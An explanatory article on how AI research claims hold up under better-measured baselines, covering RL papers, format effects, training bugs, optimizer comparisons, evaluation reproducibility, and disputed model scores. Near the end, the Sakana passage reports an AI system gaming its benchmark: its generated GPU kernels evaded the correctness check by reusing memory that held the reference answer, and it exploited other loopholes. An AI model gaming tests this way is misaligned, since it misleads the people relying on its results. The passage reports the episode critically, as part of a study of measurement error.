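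The model also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research, but they might write more code because it has become fun. The calculation relies on what people choose to do instead of what they say about AI's value, but those choices also depend on how much they think AI helps. Kwa still thinks the true figure is probably above two, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, partly because AI helps with more than code. Others at METR disagree.

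Judged effort is an attempt to allow for the difficulty of the code. Epoch AI had three language models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each change merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex. The judges had instructions to give low estimates for large but mechanical changes. Epoch AI then added up the hours for each day on which one of 41 core contributors had worked on a merged change:

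| Quarter | Days of work by a contributor | Judged at 12 hours or more | Judged at 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By the second quarter of 2026, about one day in twelve held more work than a person could do by hand that day, even without sleeping. The size of the increase depends on the baseline. The share of days judged at 12 hours or more was about two thirds higher than in the second quarter of 2025, but more than three times as high as in the third quarter of 2025. The data for the second quarter of 2025 cover only 101 days, just after the project's launch, and that quarter's 2.0% in the last column comes from two of them.

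The three judges ranked the changes in nearly the same order but disagreed about the number of hours. For the typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so the share of days above any fixed limit depends heavily on the choice of judge. The trend in the estimates is more reliable than their level, provided the judges' errors stay constant as the code evolves.

Estimates of effort are less easily inflated by padding than counts of merged code, but they too include work that nobody would have done by hand, like the researcher's website. Epoch AI therefore treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved. The figures also can't show whether Codex became a better product any sooner.

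## Published gains re-run against a properly measured baseline

Outsiders can't repeat most of METR's work at Anthropic because they don't have the data. Academic researchers publish more, often including their code and test questions, so other people can check whether a reported gain holds up. In a well-known check of search engine research, *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected results that papers had reported between 1998 and 2008 on the test collections of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, many statistically significant, yet there was little evidence that search had improved in ten years. The baselines were often worse than the median system in the original TREC evaluation, and only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic system. Lin (2018) made the same complaint, and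 *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) raised similar doubts about metric learning, which trains networks to judge how alike two images are.

A baseline score can be too low for several reasons. The scoring program may look for the answer somewhere the old model doesn't put it. The tester may choose a temperature or length limit that happens to suit the new method. Researchers may spend weeks tuning their own method but copy the old one's settings from an earlier paper. The baseline's training code may contain a bug. None of this requires bad faith. Researchers will look for a mistake when their new method scores badly, but they are less likely to when the baseline does, because a low baseline makes their method look better. Repeating the test won't expose the error, because every run contains it.

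### Seven papers on reinforcement learning

Many recent claims of this kind concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts problems, mostly in mathematics, whose answers a program can check, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Researchers often start from a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions.

In spring 2025, several papers reported that reinforcement learning worked with surprisingly little information. *Spurious Rewards* reported large gains from rewarding answers at random, and other papers reported gains from rewarding a model for being confident or training it on a single problem. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven such papers. They compared the models' reported scores before training with scores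 for the same models in the official releases and in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, which had tested many models under one set of conditions. In most of the seven papers, the starting scores were much too low.

*Spurious Rewards* used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems. According to Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards*, the paper put the untrained model at 49.4%, while *A Sober Look* measured 64.3%. Two other research groups had also measured about 64%. The choice of baseline changes the reported gains as follows:

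| What the training rewarded | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer in the right format | 65.8% | 16.4 | 1.5 |
| Answers chosen at random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Wrong answers | 74.0% | 24.6 | 9.7 |
| The model's own most common answer | 75.9% | 26.5 | 11.6 |
| Correct answers | 78.2% | 28.8 | 13.9 |

Random rewards seem to achieve about three quarters of the gain from correct ones when measured against the lower baseline, but just under half against the higher one. The claim that random rewards do almost as well as correct ones therefore depends heavily on the starting score, although the claim that they produce some gain holds with either baseline.

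The last column is a rough guide, because it compares a trained model's score from one test setup with an untrained model's score from another. A better setup might have raised both scores. Chandak and colleagues could not rule this out, because they compared published numbers and did not rerun the models. They argue that if a different prompt or temperature can raise the untrained model's score by 15 points without any training, a similar rise after training is poor evidence that the model reasons better.

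*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on a single problem raised its smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. *A Sober Look* measured the same model at 51.7% before that training.

A later version of the single-problem paper adds a stricter baseline, in which the researchers trained the same model with a reward for any final answer the scoring program could read, whether or not it was right. Training on one problem beat this baseline by 8.6 points, so about 29 points of the 37.6-point gain came from what Wang and colleagues call format correction. In one example of what needed correcting, they asked the untrained model for the roots of an equation, and it repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer.

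The paper's main comparison is unaffected because it is between two trained models. Training on the one chosen problem and training on 1,209 problems that included it both gave 73.6%. But the tie is less surprising if most of the available gain came from learning to finish with a readable answer, which one problem may be enough to teach.

In some of the seven papers, training seems to have left the model no better than its true starting point, or worse. Baobao Algorithm Notes summarises the analysis paper by paper in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* had tested its base model on school mathematics in an answer format that the model could not follow. In the usual format, the untrained model scored higher than the trained one. The trained model in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* did not beat its base model's official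 score, which came from prompts containing worked examples. The paper's tests had left those examples out. Chandak and colleagues accept that this comparison isn't entirely fair, but they think a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the *Spurious Rewards* team's reply, argued in effect that the untrained model has no single true score. It reported that the team's results held under several prompts. It also reported that using meaningless placeholder text, of the kind designers use to fill a page, as the instructions raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. The placeholder text beat every established prompt the team tried, including the one from *A Sober Look*.

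This is a good reason not to treat 64.3% as the correct figure. It also supports the critics, since changing the prompt, without any training, gained nearly as many points as training with random rewards. The version of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 ICML conference keeps the claim, reporting gains of 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. It proposes that random rewards work because the training algorithm limits how far each update can change the model. This limit introduces a bias that can strengthen behaviors the model already has, even when the rewards carry no information. If so, random rewards bring out an existing ability, which is close to what Chandak and colleagues suspected.

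### Scoring the same answers twice

Comparing published numbers doesn't show whether a fairer test would have raised the trained model's score too. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring the same answers twice. It examines a different claim, that training on mathematics also improves a model in other subjects. Wang and colleagues had reported that training on a single mathematics problem raised a model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%.

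In one of Lyu's examples, both models had to choose the average speed of a girl who ran 100 metres. The base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model ended with the letter B inside a box, mathematical formatting that its training had encouraged. Both were right, but a scoring program marked the base model wrong because it reads only boxed answers.

Lyu took scoring programs from public code and compared them with one that accepts a clearly stated answer anywhere in the text. The calculation is simple:

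format gain = (gain according to the public program) − (gain according to the program that reads both forms)

On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, training raised measured accuracy by 30.6 points when the scoring program read only boxed answers. When a program that read both answer forms scored the same answers, the rise was 9.8 points, so the other 20.8 points came from a change in answer format.

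Over 46 such comparisons, covering four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain was 22.5 points when scored by the public programs. It fell to 4.0 points when one program read both answer forms, so 82% of the reported gain came from the format. Lyu wrote that program, which could have been biased, but the share was 77% when independent language models read a sample of the answers. When the prompt asked for a boxed answer, the share was still 79%, because the trained models followed that request more often.

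These figures don't apply directly to published results. Lyu generated new answers with new prompts, and some of the scoring programs came from projects that don't use them on these benchmarks. On a pair of larger models trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from the format. The pooled figure leaves out comparisons without a clear gain, and including every comparison with a non-zero gain lowers it to 75%. The scoring program's effect does carry over. For the same pair of models, benchmark and prompt, the largest and smallest gains measured with the public programs differed by a median of 15 points.

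In mathematics, Lyu found almost no format gain with scoring programs that read the last box, because both models put nearly all their readable answers in a box. In the single-problem paper, however, format accounted for most of the gain in mathematics. The two results are compatible because a better scoring program can only recover an answer that the model has stated, so it can't help when a model repeats "Highlight" until it runs out of space. Training can fix that failure, which is useful but isn't evidence of better mathematics.

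### When unreliable rewards do help

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested when these surprising results hold. They trained one Qwen model and one Llama model on mathematics and logic puzzles, using correct, random and wrong rewards. They hypothesized that unreliable rewards help only if the model can already do the task.

They measured this ability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, the estimate is:

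pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. A model with 2 correct answers in 10 attempts has a pass@1 of 20%, but its pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The model can solve the problem but usually doesn't, so training can raise its score just by making a successful approach more common.

The results mostly fit the hypothesis. On MATH-500, random rewards raised the Qwen model's score from 40.8% to 57.5% but lowered the score of the Llama model, which was weaker at mathematics, from 32.5% to 26.8%. Correct rewards helped both models. On a set of logic questions, the Qwen model started at 8.0%. Correct rewards raised its score to 46.4%, while random rewards left it at 6.8%.

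A rival explanation is that Qwen models had already been trained on the mathematics problems, so further training helped them recall the answers. Wu and colleagues gave each model the first 60% of MATH-500 problems and asked for the rest. The Qwen model reproduced the missing text exactly in 21.2% of cases and the Llama model in 3.8%, which suggests that Qwen's training data included some of these problems. But neither model could complete any puzzles in a set about invented arithmetic operations. Random rewards still raised the Qwen model's score on that set from 27.2% to 53.6% and the Llama model's from 60.4% to 69.2%. Prior exposure is therefore not necessary for the effect, though it may have contributed in mathematics.

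The hypothesis works less well on a set of counterfactual questions, where both models supposedly had the required ability. Random rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 13.6 points. The Llama model gained less than a point, but it was already at 86.4% and had little room to improve. Rewarding wrong answers made both models worse.

*Mirage or Method?* may also have used too low a baseline. *A Sober Look* measured 64.6% on MATH-500 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, against the 40.8% that Wu and colleagues used. With the higher figure, random rewards would have left the model 7 points below its starting point, and correct rewards would have gained about 6 points instead of 30. A model that can solve problems but states its answers badly will score low on a single attempt and much higher on pass@k, so its hidden ability is hard to distinguish from an understated baseline. The puzzles about invented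 operations are better evidence, because rewarding the format alone raised the Qwen model's score on them by only 10 points, compared with 26 for random rewards.

### Retesting reasoning models under one set of conditions

*A Sober Look* supplied many of the corrected baselines, but its main purpose was to measure how much scores vary when the model stays the same. The researchers ran nine models on three mathematics benchmarks, changing one condition at a time.

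On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, scores differed by up to 15 points depending on the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 also moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on five computer clusters moved its score by up to 8 points, even when averaged over several seeds. Two common testing programs gave one model 22.2% and 17.7%, but gave another identical scores. Cutting off long answers lowered scores.

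Any of these differences could account for a typical published gain if the old model's score came from one laboratory and the new model's score from another. The researchers therefore retested the published models with one testing program and the same type of machine, with ten seeds on the small benchmarks and three on the others. They also chose the best settings for each model separately, which protects the baseline from settings that suit only the newer model. Some of the average scores were:

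| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point)** | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting point)** | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% | 76.5% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen's own instruction-trained version | 15.7% | 10.7% | 82.9% |

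The first group starts from a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating a larger one. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% from further reinforcement learning, but in the retest none of their three models differed significantly from the starting model. *A Sober Look* concludes that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the benchmarks.

That verdict seems a little harsh on FastCuRL, which scored close to or slightly above DeepScaleR on every benchmark except AIME 2025. Even there, it beat the starting model by 4.7 points, or about 2.3 standard errors based on the spread between runs. That estimate ignores the uncertainty from having only 30 problems.

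The gains in the second group were large and statistically significant on several benchmarks, so *A Sober Look* doesn't show that reinforcement learning fails. The paper also shows that a second baseline matters. Alibaba's instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher on MATH-500 than the models that researchers had trained from the same base. Among the reinforcement-learning models, only Open Reasoner Zero clearly outperformed the corresponding instruction-trained model, on five of the six benchmarks. Comparing with the base model is the way to test whether reinforcement learning changes it, but someone choosing a model to use should compare with the best alternative available.

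LIMR gained 10 points on AIME 2024 but lost about a point on AIME 2025, and Oat-Zero shows nearly the same pattern. The researchers interpret this as overfitting, meaning that developers adjusted their methods until they did well on the older problems. That is plausible, because much of this work began before the 2025 competition, but the 2025 problems were also harder for these models, and 30 problems is a small sample.

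Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, did better in the retest. OpenThinker, which learned from a stronger model's solutions, scored 26.0% on AIME 2025, versus 7.3% for the instruction-trained model it started from. It also beat that model on the other five benchmarks.

### A bug in the baseline

The usual recipe for a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. In 2025, several papers reported that mixing the two kinds of training worked better. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the reported advantage to two bugs in software used to train their baselines, which made supervised fine-tuning look less effective than it was.

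Training software often divides a batch of examples into smaller pieces that fit into memory. For each piece, it calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change the model's parameters to reduce its errors. It should add up the gradients from all the pieces and update the model once. A bug introduced in September 2024 in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, made the software pass on only the first piece's gradient and ignore the others it had calculated. This happened when the software kept part of its work in the computer's main memory to save space on the graphics processor. Training continued without an error message and produced a weaker model.

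The other bug affected how the software averaged errors. Suppose one piece contains 10 tokens with an average error of 2, and another contains 90 tokens with an average error of 1. The average error per token is (10 × 2 + 90 × 1) / 100, or 1.1. The faulty code would have averaged the two averages and gotten 1.5, so each token in the short piece would have counted nine times as much as a token in the long one.

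Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, which makes this an unusually clean ablation. Each figure is an average over six benchmarks and three training runs:

| Fine-tuned baseline | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3% |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1% |
| Gradients fixed | 53.4% |
| Both fixed | 54.0% |
| Separate software without the gradient bug | 53.8% |

The last row is the strongest evidence because the repaired software matched an independent implementation. Beating rivals would be weaker evidence, since researchers could keep adjusting a baseline until it did.

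The mixed methods ran on other software, so the gradient bug had weakened only the baseline in each comparison. On six mathematics benchmarks, the corrected baseline, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, averaged 57.0%, while the best mixed method, SRFT, had a reported average of 53.2%. With a tenth of the reinforcement-learning steps, the corrected baseline still averaged 55.6%. On Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, the corrected baseline averaged 43.7% and the best mixed method 21.5%.

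The problem in the SRFT paper was instead the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. The paper's fine-tuned baseline used a rate ten times lower than the other papers did. Limozin and colleagues measured an average of 48.3% for the baseline with SRFT's published settings and 53.8% with the other papers' settings. The higher baseline reduced SRFT's lead over fine-tuning alone from 7.6 points to 2.1.

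Critics can also understate a rival's score. When Limozin and colleagues retrained LUFFY, one of the mixed methods, it averaged 46.3% in mathematics in a single run, below the 50.1% its developers had reported. Fine-tuning alone averaged 52.2% with the bugs fixed, which is higher than either figure. The case against SRFT is weaker, because it still had the best average on three benchmarks outside mathematics, with 62.5% against 59.9% for the corrected recipe. Two of the other papers did not describe their fine-tuning in enough detail to confirm that the bugs affected them.

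The retest invalidates the original papers' evidence that mixing the two kinds of training beats the standard recipe, but it doesn't show that mixing is useless. Mixing might still improve a properly fine-tuned model, which the original papers did not test. Other research that used the same software may have similar errors. DeepSpeed has since adopted the fix for the gradient bug.

### Faster training, with equal tuning

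An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in a model's parameters. For years, most developers of language models have used AdamW. Many papers have proposed replacements that supposedly reach the same quality 1.4 to 2 times as fast. That would save a great deal of money in the initial training on large amounts of text, which accounted for over 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek V3, for example.

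*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared the optimizer AdamW with ten alternatives. Many earlier papers had used AdamW with settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 model. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made training with AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore seem to double training speed without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW.

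Giving every optimizer the same settings would also be unfair. For example, the best value of weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks a model's parameters during training, was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would handicap at least one of them. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately. They varied one setting at a time, keeping the best value of each, and cycled through the settings until nothing improved. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of training text, and estimated the best settings for their largest models from the trend.

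No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best, including Muon and Soap, were about 1.3 times as fast on the smallest models (0.1 billion parameters), but only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion parameters and a large amount of training text.

The remaining gain may be smaller still. Wen and colleagues mainly counted how much text each optimizer needed to reach a given quality. Muon and similar optimizers also need more computation per step, though good software can keep this overhead below 10%. A 1.1-fold speed-up means about 9% less text, and an overhead near 10% would cancel it. But the largest model tested was tiny by commercial standards, so the tests can't show whether the advantage keeps shrinking at larger scales. The developers of Kimi K2, a far larger model, chose a variant of Muon.

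The timing of the comparison mattered too. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. The optimizers' ranking sometimes changed more than once during this period, so a comparison made halfway through training could have led to the wrong conclusion about which was best.

Carefully tuned comparisons can still disagree. Semenov and colleagues ran a similar comparison at about the same time and found that two other optimizers, AdEMAMix and Mars, outperformed Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier gradients, and AdEMAMix and Mars work partly by averaging out noise. The two groups also had different hardware, which made different batch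 sizes efficient. This explanation comes from one side of the disagreement and rests on what Wen and colleagues call an initial investigation. If it is right, both results could be correct, and the best optimizer would depend on the available hardware.

Semenov's larger experiments used batches similar in size to Wen's, but the tuning differed. Semenov and colleagues carried some learning rates over from smaller models, while Wen and colleagues generally found that higher rates worked better. Researchers who set out to compare optimizers fairly can therefore still disagree about how much tuning is enough.

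### Prompting advice and a nonsense control

People who use AI tools share prompt advice much as researchers publish training methods, but usually with less testing. Spurious Rewards shows how easily a tip can seem to work. Adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15.0 points and that of a smaller model in the same family by 24.2 points. Someone who found this by trial and error could convincingly explain it by saying that writing a program forces a model to set out its calculations precisely.

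Meaningless placeholder text raised the larger model's score by 19.4 points, so a large gain over the default prompt is not enough to show that the content of a tip matters, though it might. The default prompt may suit the model so badly that almost any change would help. A test of prompting advice could therefore compare the tip with a placebo, such as irrelevant text of the same length, as well as with the ordinary prompt and with no extra instructions.

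Advice that works for one model can also fail for another. In *A Sober Look*, models trained to follow instructions did best with a mathematics prompt in their developers' format, and worse with only the question. Base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better with only the question. A tip tested on a base model two years ago is therefore weak evidence about how to prompt a current chatbot, which has had far more training in following instructions.

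Gloaguen and colleagues' comparison of AGENTS.md files is the most useful test of everyday advice so far, because it included coding agents with no instruction file. Without that baseline, the developer-written files' advantage over the AI-written ones would have looked like proof that good instructions help.

An instruction file can be useful even if it doesn't help the agent solve more tasks. For example, it might keep the agent out of a certain folder, and a programmer can check that by looking at whether the agent obeyed. Testing whether the file makes the agent better at solving problems requires running the same tasks with and without it.

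## Outsiders' re-runs of developers' claims about their models

Limozin and colleagues could find the bugs in other researchers' baselines because the training software was public. Companies keep most of their best models on their own servers. An outsider who doubts an announced score can pay to send the model the same questions, but has to guess how the company ran the original test unless the company explains it.

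Companies seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to re-run their tests. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and looked for the minimum settings a re-run needs: the temperature and maximum answer length and, for agents, the harness, the test plan and its limits. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outside tester had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' reports included 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' included none.

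The true gap may be somewhat smaller. Part of the data comes from public leaderboards, which can leave out settings that appear in a developer's own paper, and some models don't let users set the temperature. But a tester who has to search several documents for a length limit will probably guess it.

### What another tester needs

FrontierMath is a set of about 350 very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* documents how the institute ran models on them, and its record is unusually complete:

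| What to record | Epoch AI's entry |
|---|---|
| Model version and effort | A dated name, such as o4-mini-2025-04-16, with high reasoning effort |
| Prompt | The full text, including tips on how to approach a problem |
| Tools | Python with a listed set of libraries, at most 30 seconds per call |
| Budget | 1,000,000 tokens per problem, with a forced answer after 660,000 |
| Scoring rule | One point for a correct answer, none for a wrong or missing one |
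| Tasks | 290 private problems in the main set and 48 in the hardest set |
| Raw outputs | Full logs for the public problems |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. More effort usually raises both the score and the cost. The number of attempts matters just as much, since pass@k rises with every extra attempt.

Testers also need to know which tasks the developer left out. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 16 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that didn't run reliably on its machines, and notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Because Epoch AI's list is public, readers can work out that excluding those 16 tasks would change one model's published score only slightly, from 59.9% to 59.8%.

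A tester who keeps a model's raw outputs can correct a scoring error without running the model again. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two of its hardest problems. The scoring program for one was wrong, so Epoch AI rescored the stored answers and gave credit to five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 that had answered correctly. The other problem was itself wrong, so Epoch AI had to run the corrected version on every model that had scored above 10%, which would have been impossible for any model OpenAI had retired.

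*Best Practice* (2026) adds that testers should record which company hosted the model and the exact revision of the test code. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Even a tester with all these records can't expect to get the same answers. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely next token, so the same request should in theory always produce the same text. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that when the company gave a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, it got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times.

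Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

Rounding alone doesn't make the answers vary, because the same additions in the same order always give the same result. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order changes because a server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits long sums among the processor's units in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. The rounding in one person's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is, which that person can't see or control. Many people instead blame the processor's parallel units for finishing in an unpredictable order, but the lab says the operations that produce a model's answers don't have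 this problem.

A difference in the last digit usually doesn't change the text. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that choice. All 1,000 answers about Feynman began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26, although the company had not tried hard to optimise it. The team behind SGLang, another program for running models, also identified varying batch sizes as the largest cause. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports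 two separate training runs with identical curves after a similar fix.

This fix helps people who run a downloadable model on their own machines, though a different processor or software version may still change the answers. Customers of a commercial service can't install it. Identical answers also wouldn't make a score more accurate, for the reason Miller gave against setting the temperature to zero. An outsider should therefore check whether two scores agree within their standard errors, not whether the answers match word for word.

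### When the model behind the name changes

A developer can replace a hosted model while keeping its name. Dated version names reduce this problem. Companies that host the same downloadable model may also run it differently, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory or limiting how much text it can read. The International Network advises testers to try a few tasks first and look into any large difference from published scores.

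Epoch AI did something similar with DeepSeek-V3.2. To keep its problems private, it used a hosting company called Fireworks instead of the developer's own service. The model did equally well on public benchmarks through either service. But so many requests failed on Fireworks that Epoch AI used only a random sample of 100 problems, which made the standard error larger.

Once a developer retires a model, outsiders can only study the answers someone has saved. They can't give it new tasks, run it alongside its successor or repeat a test to see whether an old score was lucky. Downloadable weights avoid this problem if they are the same ones the developer tested.

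### Reflection 70B

In September 2024, Matt Shumer, the head of a start-up called HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B and called it the best open-source model in the world. It was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with extra training in noticing and correcting its own mistakes. Shumer reported scores of 89.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The GSM8K score drew suspicion at once. The researcher Hugh Zhang pointed out that more than 1% of the test's official answers were probably wrong, so a model that really solved the problems should have scored lower.

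The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the public weights on MMLU. They scored about the same as the older Llama 3 70B and clearly below Llama 3.1 70B, the model Reflection was supposed to improve. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave the firm private access to a hosted version. The hosted version scored higher but still fell short of the claims, and the firm could not tell why the public weights were different. Some users suspected that the hosted version was passing their requests to Anthropic's Claude.

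Shumer apologised within a week, saying he had gotten ahead of himself. In October, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data, published an account of what went wrong, along with weights, data and test code. He denied using Claude. He had also found a bug in the original test, which used a language model to decide whether an answer matched the official one. If that judge returned anything except a yes or a no, such as an error message, the code counted the answer as correct. With the bug fixed, the GSM8K score fell from 99.2% to 95.2%, and the score on MATH, a harder set of problems, fell from 79.7% to 70.8%.

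The bug affected only the mathematics scores, so it can't explain the poor MMLU result. The corrected scores also came from the developer, Chaudhary, and included an MMLU score slightly above the original claim. Publishing the code made them easier to check than the first set, but it was not an independent re-run.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, while most rivals solved about 2%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that Epoch AI tested the released model the following April and got a score closer to 10%.

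Chance can't account for the 15-point gap, which is about four standard errors given the 180 problems in OpenAI's test and the 290 in Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggested three other explanations. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computing power per problem, and its 180 problems came from an earlier version of the benchmark.

The change in problems also can't fully explain the difference in scores, at least if the larger set kept nearly all of the earlier problems. A model that solves a quarter of 180 problems has solved 45, so it would score about 15% on the set of 290 even if it failed every new problem.

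OpenAI's reply fits the other two explanations and adds a fourth, that the model had changed. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that the December score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and that OpenAI had since optimised the model for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, but the company had drawn attention to the higher one.

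A second test supports the view that the model had changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, found the released o3 much weaker than the December preview. In *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, Marcus compares the 75% OpenAI advertised on one of these tests with the 56% ARC Prize could reliably get from the released models.

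Marcus's title slightly overstates this evidence. Neither Epoch AI nor ARC Prize had the December model and settings, so neither could show that the December scores were false. They did show that customers could not buy what OpenAI had demonstrated, which is more useful to know when choosing a model. Arena's voters had similarly judged a Llama 4 model that nobody could download.

It is still unknown how much each cause contributed. A similar gap appeared earlier with o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32%. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI as saying of that gap, "We lack full insight into their methods."

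### Sakana's faster GPU code

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels, the small programs that do calculations on a graphics processor. Sakana said its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, the standard software. It also published thousands of the kernels, so anyone with a suitable processor could test their speed.

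Within about a day, a programmer who posts as main_horse had timed a kernel that Sakana listed as 150 times faster, and found it was about three times slower. Sakana's test checked whether each kernel gave the same result as PyTorch. This kernel seemed to pass by reusing memory that still held PyTorch's result, so it could return the right answer without computing it. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a mistake in the kernel's code with the help of a language model. He added that Sakana should have been suspicious because its two benchmark runs gave wildly different results.

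Sakana apologised and thanked main_horse. It explained that its system had found a flaw in the test code that let kernels avoid the correctness check in some cases, and had found other ways to exploit the benchmark's tasks. Sakana closed many of these loopholes, promised to revise its paper, and later published a stricter benchmark for kernels.

This could have happened without anyone intending it. Sakana's system generated many kernels and kept those that scored best, so it was more likely to keep a kernel whose speed the test overstated than one it timed correctly. This is another case of the winner's curse, but the error came from a flawed test rather than chance. Measuring the winning kernel again would not have helped, because the same test would have repeated the error.

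### Two correct scores for one model

Scores sometimes differ because the test setups differ, even though nobody has made a mistake. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small interactive games that come without instructions. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model to score 100% on the benchmark. ARC Prize verified that score, but the run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

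Both figures are right. The standard score should be used to compare Astra with other models on the same setup. The adapted score is better evidence of what Astra can do with software adapted to it, which matters more to a company building a product around the model. Comparing Astra's adapted score of 100% with a rival's standard score would credit Astra for the effect of the setup.

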